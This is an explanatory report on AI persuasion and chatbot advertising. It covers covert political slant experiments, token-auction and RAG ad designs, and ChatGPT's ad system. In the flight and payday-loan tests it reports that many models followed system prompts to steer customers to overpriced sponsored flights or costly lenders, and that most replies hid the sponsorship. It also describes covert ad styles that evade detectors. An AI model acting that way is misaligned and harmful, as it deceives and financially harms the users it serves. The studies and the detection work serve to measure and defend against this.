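The last row has had the most attention, but its points differ from those on Hackenburg's scale. Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a no, so the 1 and the 21 are shares of respondents. They aren't shares of real votes, because nobody was voting and no campaign was arguing back. Turning a scale into yes or no also makes small movements near the middle look large. On the original scale, which has a range of four, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12 points out of 100. That is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found, so this conversation was not unusually persuasive.

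The covert effect is so small that it may not be real. The 1-point estimate has an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The three-question average is more precise and just passes the researchers' preregistered test for statistical significance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no significant effect and no sign of one building up.

### Why the covert version did so little

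The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. Without these changes, exposure would have been even lower.

Low exposure is only part of the explanation. The covert instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.034 divided by 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

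The mentions were also short: the sentences about basic income had a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and the model did not stay on the subject to answer objections. The amount of information predicted persuasion in both of Hackenburg's studies, so a passing remark should have little effect.

Timing also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the last covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or about 0.14 for those who saw an argument. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because people's use of the chatbot determined who was in it, but it suggests that some of the tenfold difference comes from the covert effect fading over time. Velez and colleagues had planned another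 survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have remained.

Hidden slant can move people when they are already thinking about the subject, so concealment itself probably doesn't explain the small covert effect on basic income. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some participants' chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. Their views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of participants whose chatbot was instructed to be balanced, five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after about nine weeks. Jakesch and colleagues had found an effect of about 0.2 with their slanted writing assistant, also on social media.

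For this reason, Velez and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. Their main experiment is good evidence about a chatbot that inserts a topic into unrelated conversations, as Grok did crudely with South Africa. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives a slanted answer when a user asks about politics, which is how a bias from training usually appears.

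Such questions are fairly rare, however. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own service, 0.3% of conversations were about immigration. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration once or twice a year and politics in general about 30 times. A broad political slant would so have many more chances to influence people than a slant on one issue, but auditors would also have more chances to find it.

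### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

People in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the comparison group did for being biased and for trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. These averages could reflect a few people spotting the slant clearly or many having a vague suspicion. Measured in standard deviations, the open conversation raised the same ratings about ten times as much.

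The covert group was also less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since users who sense manipulation may leave for a competitor. The evidence for such a deterrent is modest. Trust in the service and the number of messages sent did not detectably change during the eight weeks, although the researchers were paying participants to stay active.

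False claims may be even harder to notice than slant. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

General warnings have not helped much. Science News reports that people remained susceptible to the slanted writing assistant when the researchers tested a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. Such labels identify the source but give readers no reason to doubt the argument.

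A warning about political bias does give such a reason. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Velez and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was arguing for the consensus among economists, so distrust made people less likely to give up their misconceptions. A useful warning would have to single out chatbots that really are slanted, and an operator that hid a slant would be unlikely to provide one.

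### Years of use and whole populations

The longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks, but some people will use the same chatbot for years. Whether small effects add up depends on how they fade. Suppose a slanted chatbot pushes a user's opinion by the same amount every month, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that about this share remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. Under these assumptions, the total would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times a single month's push.

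Shifts in opinion don't seem to fade that steadily. At 40% a month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% of the models' effect after five to ten months. If that 14% never faded, five years of monthly pushes would leave more than eight times the effect of a single push. Both calculations assume that an argument works as well the sixtieth time as the first, which is doubtful. The basic-income experiment can't settle this, because the topic came up in only about two conversations for each person in the covert group.

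The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users. They had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the experiment began, so they may have trusted it less than they would a chatbot they had used for years. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas an operator could also use post-training. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

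Even a small effect could matter if enough people were exposed. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on the follow-up to the writing-assistant study, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". With an effect of one percentage point, two million Pennsylvania voters would have to use the same slanted chatbot to reach that number. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed people in both directions. An operator that favoured one side would push everyone the same way, and would gain little from people who already agreed.

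Randomized experiments also miss how people influence one another. Facebook's voting message brought several times as many people to the polls through close friends as it did directly, and a slanted answer could likewise spread through conversations, news reports and posts. Friends and rival news sources could also correct it. An experiment with a few thousand strangers across three states can't measure either process. If nearly everyone used the same slanted chatbot, researchers would have no good comparison group, because the few people who avoided it would probably differ from the rest in other ways, including their politics.

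## Sponsored recommendations inside a chatbot's answers

The chatbot in the basic-income experiment had few natural chances to raise its topic. A company selling products has many more, because people ask chatbots for shopping advice, such as which laptop to buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

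An operator can earn money from that question by placing a labelled ad beside the answer, as OpenAI has promised for ChatGPT, according to Swissinfo. It could also sell a *sponsored recommendation*, a paid suggestion within the answer itself that can read exactly like the unpaid advice around it.

### How payment could get into the answer

To promote Alder, the invented fund company, to the worker who asked where to put retirement savings, the operator's easiest option is to add a line to the system prompt. But the operator can't be sure how often the model will favour Alder as asked or how it will describe the fund.

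A more controlled method uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot looks up documents before answering. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) describe a proposed design that holds a separate auction for each paragraph of the answer. Much as search engines do, the software picks the winning ad by relevance, the advertiser's bid and the chance of a click. It then adds the ad to the material the model uses to write that paragraph.

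Advertisers could also bid on the words themselves, by paying to change the probabilities from which a model picks each token. In the *token auction* proposed by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, each advertiser has its own model, which supplies its preferred probabilities for the next token, and submits a single number as a bid. The auction software averages the probabilities, weighted by the bids:

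probability of a token = (bid₁ × p₁ + bid₂ × p₂ + …) / (bid₁ + bid₂ + …)

Suppose Alder is bidding against Birch, another invented company, and the text so far reads "For a low-fee pension, look at". Alder's model gives "Alder" an 80% chance of being the next word, and Birch's model gives it 10%. If Alder bids 3 and Birch bids 1, Alder's model gets three quarters of the weight, so the combined chance is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10%, or 62.5%.

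| Next word | Alder's model | Birch's model | Result if Alder bids 3 and Birch 1 | Result if both bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 45% |
| Birch | 10% | 70% | 25% | 40% |
| Anything else | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 15% |

The payment rule resembles an auction in which the winner pays only what was needed to win. Alder pays nothing if the same word would have come up without its bid. If the bid changed the word to "Alder", the company pays the lowest bid that would have had that effect. With bids of 3 and 1, Alder pays about 0.45 on average for this word, well below its bid.

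Dütting and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, tried the method on a modified version of Google's Bard, with ads for a fictitious airline and a fictitious Hawaiian resort. When the airline had all the weight, the text mentioned only the airline. At similar bids, the text promoted a flight and a stay together, and when the resort had three quarters of the weight, the text left out the airline. With two competing hotels, the text usually promoted one or the other, but near equal bids the model garbled the names and advertised hotels that didn't exist.

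The auction is designed for space set aside for commercial content, such as a box in a chatbot's window. In an ordinary answer, the operator would presumably want its own model to influence the text too. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) proposes choosing the output probabilities that give the bidders the highest total payoff, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model's answer. This is much the same trade-off as in post-training, with advertisers' payoffs in place of raters' rewards. If the penalty is weak, an advertiser could therefore get a near-certain mention for a modest payment.

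*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication, and suggests having advertisers bid on a finished answer instead. These auctions are still mostly theory. In January 2026, Heineking and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet deployed advertising in the text of models' responses. Nearly all the experiments on models and shoppers have used the simplest method, instructing the model.

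### Sponsored flights at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could see two economy flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsored the site, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The system prompt asked the model to favour the sponsors, in one version by trying to "guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", but did not forbid recommending the cheaper flight.

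Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with the cheaper airline. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The table shows averages for five of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight |
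|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude favoured the sponsor least often but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. It also almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had chosen, whereas Grok did so about 95% of the time. Perhaps Claude treated the sponsored flight as just another option that needed no disclosure. Across all the models, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship. Most newer models gave the price, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight.

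A model's training, and not only its instructions, affects how far it will go along with a sponsor. Some models mostly recommended the cheaper flight, though all of them received the same instructions. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsored flight less. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

The models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers with prestigious jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and to 49% of those in more precarious circumstances, such as warehouse workers. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the customers' apparent wealth. But the well-off customers were travelling to concerts and holidays, while the others had family or work emergencies, so the trip's purpose may also have contributed. In a version that stated how much money the customer had, the models still recommended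 the sponsored flight 21% of the time to people who could afford only the cheaper one.

Recommending an overpriced flight does relatively mild harm, because the customer can still make the trip. Wu and colleagues also had customers ask for help with money problems, such as being unable to pay for a brother's insulin. They used a system prompt to instruct the models to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, but only when the models assessed this as "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models in this test did so in more than 60%.

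A similar test with maths homework had a less worrying result. Every model tried to solve the problem instead of sending the student to a sponsored study service. Some also promoted the service, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of replies and Claude in 25%, but GPT-5.1 never did.

### Twelve models and a request for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. (This is a different Maier from the one who reanalysed the nudge studies.) The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for a small Microsoft model to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53%.

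The tendency to favour sponsors clearly isn't limited to the original 23 models. The claim that most models do so more than half the time is less secure, because only three of these twelve did. The measured rate also depends on the judge. Both teams used language models to classify replies, and when Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge.

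Disclosure was even harder to measure. In an early version of the reproduction, the models seemed to conceal sponsorship only 3% of the time, because the judge had been reading their private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the customer. After Maier and colleagues limited the judge to the text a customer would see, the open models concealed the sponsorship in 72% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight.

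Maier and colleagues also report a close match with Wu and colleagues' statistical model of GPT-3.5's choices, with a value of 0.81 against the original 0.86. But the two numbers are probably on different scales. The 0.81 is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. The model's recommendation rates are better evidence of a match. When Maier and colleagues raised a customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000, the share of cases in which GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight rose from 10–15% to about 90%. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference.

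The payday-loan result looked worse than before, with the two OpenAI models promoting a lender in all 200 replies and the open models in 96%. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also count as promotion. They checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish such a low rate. The true rate of promotion is probably high, though 96% is best read as an upper limit.

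They then changed the customer's message, which Wu and colleagues had not tried. The most effective addition was a request that the model list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. By comparison, a system-prompt instruction to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

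The paper's title overstates the table's role, because the request also included an instruction to choose by price. A different request with that instruction but no table reduced the rates to 2% and 7%, and nobody tested a table alone. Telling the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors was about as effective, with rates of 4% and 2%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, and some models favoured the sponsor as much as before.

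A simple rule works well for flights because the customer can state it in advance and the model can check it against a price. A rule for choosing a good therapist or a novel is harder to write. The customer also has to suspect a problem, and a table can include only the options the model has been given. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching the technique in schools but accept that it would do little for someone desperate enough to consider a payday loan.

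### What shoppers notice and choose

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how people react to ads in a chatbot's replies. The researchers built a chatbot on OpenAI's models and wrote software that identified the topic of a conversation, chose a related product at random from a list of ten and told the model to work it into the reply. They compared this chatbot with one that also labelled its ads and one that had no ads. The 179 participants did everyday online tasks. They didn't know that the study was about advertising, as the researchers later explained in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

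People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, possibly because naming a product makes advice seem more specific. Even with a label, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Those whose chatbot disclosed its advertising found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Participants described the practice as manipulative once they learned what had happened. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 60 people, and the experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

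Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people who often read eBooks browse a real catalogue of Kindle titles and pick one to receive after the study. They randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone who ignored all promotion would have about a 20% chance of picking one. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

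| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

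The last column shows the average share of the books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and most fell into this group. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported any bias, though they usually identified a sponsored book correctly.

The chatbot's arguments made the difference, since moving from a search page to a chat window alone had no statistically significant effect. This fits the political experiments, in which a direct argument swayed people much more than a passing remark. The often-quoted tripling, from 22% to 61%, therefore compares active selling with a form of placement that barely worked. A search page with equally persuasive descriptions might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

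Labels reduced the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have taken a label as a fact about the book rather than a reason to doubt the chatbot's advice. Hiding the sales effort reduced the share more. The secretive chatbot raised it above the 20% expected by chance by about half as much as the unrestrained one did. An operator that wants to avoid detection would therefore lose some sales, though it would still sell far more than with placement alone.

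Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The rate did not differ significantly between groups, so people seem to have valued the promoted books about as much as freely chosen ones. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about one percentage point in the search group and about five points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot. The five-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book changed their minds.

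An operator could fairly cite this as evidence that most customers don't regret taking its advice. But because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others, and nobody paid extra for them. Real sponsors may pay to promote products that would not attract attention on merit, as with the flights at twice the price. The stakes were also low, since most participants preferred a dollar to their book. People would probably be harder to steer when choosing a pension or an expensive flight.

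### Software that looks for the ads

A program might detect paid suggestions that readers miss. Ordinary ad blockers recognise ads mainly by the web addresses they come from or by how their code behaves. A suggestion inside a chatbot's answer arrives with the rest of the text, so a blocker would have to identify it from the wording alone.

Heineking and colleagues trained several ad detectors on answers from Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services. In about a third of the examples, language models had inserted an ad into the finished answer. The researchers then changed the style of the ads, as an advertiser might to evade a blocker. An overt ad praises the product openly, while a covert one mentions it as one option among several. An emotional ad might promise an unforgettable holiday, and a rational one might list features such as a low price.

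Covert ads that gave rational reasons were generally the hardest to catch. The table shows the percentage of ads that four of the detectors found.

| Detector | Ads in the style used for training | Covert, rational ads | The same style, written by newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each token | 98.3% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, comparing pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 70.9% | 62.7% |
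| Random forest, using the words in each sentence | 91.4% | 46.1% | 43.0% |

A detector learns the patterns that separate ads from ordinary text in its training examples. Sales language is an easy pattern to learn, and an emotional ad uses a lot of it. A covert, rational ad uses the same sober vocabulary as the advice around it, so a detector that relies on individual words has little to recognise. The detectors that label each token use the whole answer as context, so they can pick up subtler signs, such as a favourable adjective attached to one product name, and work better when the style changes.

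The random forest is light enough to run on any phone, but it wrongly flagged about 5% of the answers without ads, as calculated from the published scores. If one answer in a hundred contained an ad, roughly 85% of its warnings would be false, compared with about 20% for the best detector, which needs more computing power. Even the best detector had trouble marking exactly which words belonged to an ad, so a blocker based on it might delete useful advice or leave part of the promotion behind.

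All of these tests used ads that a model had inserted into finished answers. In a token auction, the bids could affect every word, so there would be no separate insertion to find. A detector given only the answer also cannot detect that a cheaper rival is missing from it. Heineking and colleagues plan to test detectors on answers generated from probabilities that favour an advertiser.

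## How ChatGPT selects its ads, and whether its answers stay independent

OpenAI sells ads in labelled boxes beneath ChatGPT's answers, not wording inside them. It says the ads don't influence the answers, a principle it calls *answer independence*, but users can't tell whether an answer would have been different if OpenAI had no advertisers.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that he hated ads, that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that they were a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). By early 2026 the company had a strong reason to reconsider, because internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026).

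On 16 January 2026 OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It said that advertising would serve its mission of making AI widely available, that answers would stay independent, and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. Users could turn off personalisation and would always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI also promised to put trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

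The American test began on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads, and people on the free plan can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the start of April, the ads were earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI announced on 31 August that the rate had reached $1 billion. This took less than 200 days, according to Daws's *ChatGPT Ads passes $1B run rate in 200 days* (2026). By October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

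That income is still small for such a large audience. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so $1 billion a year is about 83 cents per user. Revenue per person who sees ads must be higher, because some users pay for an ad-free plan and many lived in countries the ads hadn't reached by August. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports company targets of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. With the same number of users, the 2030 target would be about $83 per user.

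Advertisers may not be getting good value yet. In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) calculated in November that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the return they get from Google. One known account paid $1.72. But one account is weak evidence of typical prices, and a click may be worth more than the first sale if new customers come back and buy again. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI gives better examples, such as an online shop whose sales were three times its ad spending, but it chose those examples itself. If Rijo's figures are typical, OpenAI will have to charge less or make the ads more effective, for example by bringing them closer to the conversation.

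### How OpenAI picks an ad

OpenAI explained its system on 21 October 2026 in a post that OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists as *How we built ChatGPT’s novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. An ad stack is the set of programs that choose and deliver ads. Suppose a user is planning a first camping trip with two children and has just mentioned that the forecast is wet. Going by EconoTimes' summary of the system, an ad would reach this user as follows:

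1. Software turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "waterproof family tent", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. The software searches for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. It uses an approximate index, which is much faster than comparing every ad but can miss a good match.
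3. A language model that OpenAI has post-trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. If the user said earlier that they already own a tent, the model could put forward rain jackets instead.
4. Other programs check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and engagement. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting rules, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
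5. An auction decides which ad gets the space and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check drops the ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display.
7. The ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

The third step differs most from older search advertising, in which advertisers bid on particular words. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, notes that the model interprets what the user wants across several turns of conversation. Advertisers can supply "context hints" about suitable topics, but OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says these don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any given conversation. OpenAI's model therefore has much more influence over who sees an ad than a list of keywords would. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats.

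### Who wins the auction

OpenAI describes its method as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. It has not published the exact formula. In the simplest version, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins:

score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

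Three invented companies might compete for the camping conversation like this:

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent maker | $4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Outdoor superstore | $5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Campsite-booking site | $3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The tent maker wins, although the superstore bid more. It pays 1.5 / 0.5, or $3, the lowest bid that would have matched the superstore's score. If the auction ignored relevance, the superstore would win and pay $4. The tent maker also has a reason to make its ad fit the conversation better, because a relevance score of 0.6 would cut its price to $2.50. Raising its bid to $6 would change nothing, and bidding less than $3 would lose the space, so it makes sense to bid what a click is worth to it.

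The outcome depends heavily on what "relevance" measures. If it measures the predicted chance of a click, each ad's score is roughly the money OpenAI can expect from showing it, and an ad that frightens parents about hypothermia could score highly. If it measures how well the product suits the user's needs, the same ad should score poorly. OpenAI says the system considers "expected relevance and outcomes" and tries to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but it has not published the weights that determine which takes priority when the two conflict.

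How advertisers pay also affects OpenAI's incentives. The company introduced bidding by the click in May, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and advertisers can now also ask the system to look for people likely to buy or sign up. An operator paid by the view earns more by showing more ads, which is easier in long conversations, while one paid by the click earns more when the ads are persuasive or well matched to the user. A good match is better for the user than a persuasive ad, since someone who needs a tent may welcome a relevant offer.

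### Sponsored Agents

On 16 September, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The camper could ask the tent maker's agent questions that the ad's picture and headline don't cover, such as whether a tent sleeps four or fits in a small car. OpenAI had suggested in January that people would soon be able to ask questions about an ad before buying.

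ChatGPT's answers are still independent in the narrow sense that the advertiser pays for the agent's replies and not for ChatGPT's. But users read the paid answers in the same app and in much the same form as unpaid ones. In April, when a conversational ad format was still in development, The Next Web argued that the format could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more than anything Google or Meta had tried.

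The eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests why this format could be valuable. A chatbot told to persuade got far more people to pick sponsored books than one that only listed them first, even when those books were labelled as sponsored. A Sponsored Agent could be closer to the persuasive chatbot, while an ad box under an answer is closer to the listing. The comparison is imperfect because people who click an ad know they are about to deal with a seller and may be more careful, and they are also likely to be interested already.

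A Sponsored Agent could influence ChatGPT's answers even without any link between the two programs. If the agent's replies stayed in the same conversation, the advertiser's claims would be part of the input for ChatGPT's next answer. OpenAI could prevent this by keeping the agent's conversation separate from ChatGPT's.

The ads are also becoming more like the rest of ChatGPT. In October OpenAI announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image for the user, labelled and separate from that image. Benji Shomair of OpenAI said in an interview, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, that the company wants ads to be "very native". A native ad matches the content around it. OpenAI can now alter an advertiser's headline, translate its text or change the page it links to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). OpenAI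 therefore writes part of some of the ads it sells, including the introduction that its model generates.

### What separate systems rule out

The models and code that handle advertising are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers. The ad system receives the conversation but, if OpenAI's description is complete, sends nothing back to the answering model. This would rule out the simplest kinds of paid influence, such as a token auction or an instruction to favour sponsors, because neither can work unless information about advertisers reaches that model.

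The timing of ads supports the claim that ChatGPT's answers are independent of them. ChatGPT doesn't delay its reply when the ad system is slow or broken, and it drops ads that arrive too late. An answer finished before the auction can't depend on who wins, although later answers in the same conversation could.

OpenAI runs both the ad system and the chatbot, so its advertising goals can shape the answers even if the code is separate. Suppose it tests two versions of ChatGPT that give equally accurate camping advice, but one usually ends by offering to recommend equipment. More users reply to that version, their next messages are about shopping, and each reply creates another space for an ad. If OpenAI keeps whichever version brings in more money, or just more messages, it will keep the one that offers recommendations. Advertising would then have influenced the answers even though no company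 paid for a mention. Post-training could have the same effect, because it can turn raters' slight preference for such offers into a very strong habit of making them.

OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is meant to rule out some of this. But ad revenue can also rise with other measures, such as the number of messages, the number of days on which people return and the share of conversations about shopping. The February announcement restates the principles under similar headings, but under "Long-term value", where the January version had the promise about time, it describes how ads can help people find products. This doesn't withdraw the promise, since the announcement refers readers to the earlier principles, but the emphasis changed within a month.

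An operator could also make its chatbot less critical of advertisers. Newspapers have long kept their advertising staff separate from their reporters, yet editors have still had to worry about offending large advertisers. If ChatGPT became less likely to mention a company's recalls or poor reviews after that company started spending heavily on ads, the cause could be a "brand safety" decision made outside the ad system. There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI.

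OpenAI can change its rules. John Battelle, a journalist who watched Google and Facebook introduce their first ads, wrote the day after the test began that the boxes looked harmless. But his *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) points to what he considered a large loophole in the company's announcement, which reserves the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". The same announcement lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true", so the reservation covers the form of the ads and does not explicitly extend to the answers. Still, Sponsored Agents arrived seven months later. Asad Awan, who spoke to reporters for OpenAI in May, told Axios that ads "do not influence the core organic model". That wording does not rule out sponsored models alongside the core one.

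### What outsiders have measured

The most detailed independent study is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August by Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación. The first three also discuss it in a Brookings article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers ran a sock puppet audit, creating 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations.

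Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product. All the researchers' evidence suggested that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text, which confirms what OpenAI says about the layout. It doesn't show whether the answers above the ads were independent, because that would require comparing the answers.

The study's main finding was that accounts representing poorer people were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income (an odds ratio of 0.98). This compounds, so if two accounts were $50,000 apart in income, the richer one's odds would be about 36% of the poorer one's. Because the published ratio is rounded, this figure could be between 28% and 47%. If the poorer account had a 3% chance of an ad in a given conversation,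 the richer one would have about a 1% chance.

This gap isn't simply the result of wealthier people paying for an ad-free plan, since the study covered the free and low-cost plans. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI targets the poor, because advertisers' own targeting or differences between the conversations could explain it. The researchers couldn't tell which did. They found no significant effect of race, but warned that they had too few accounts to rule one out.

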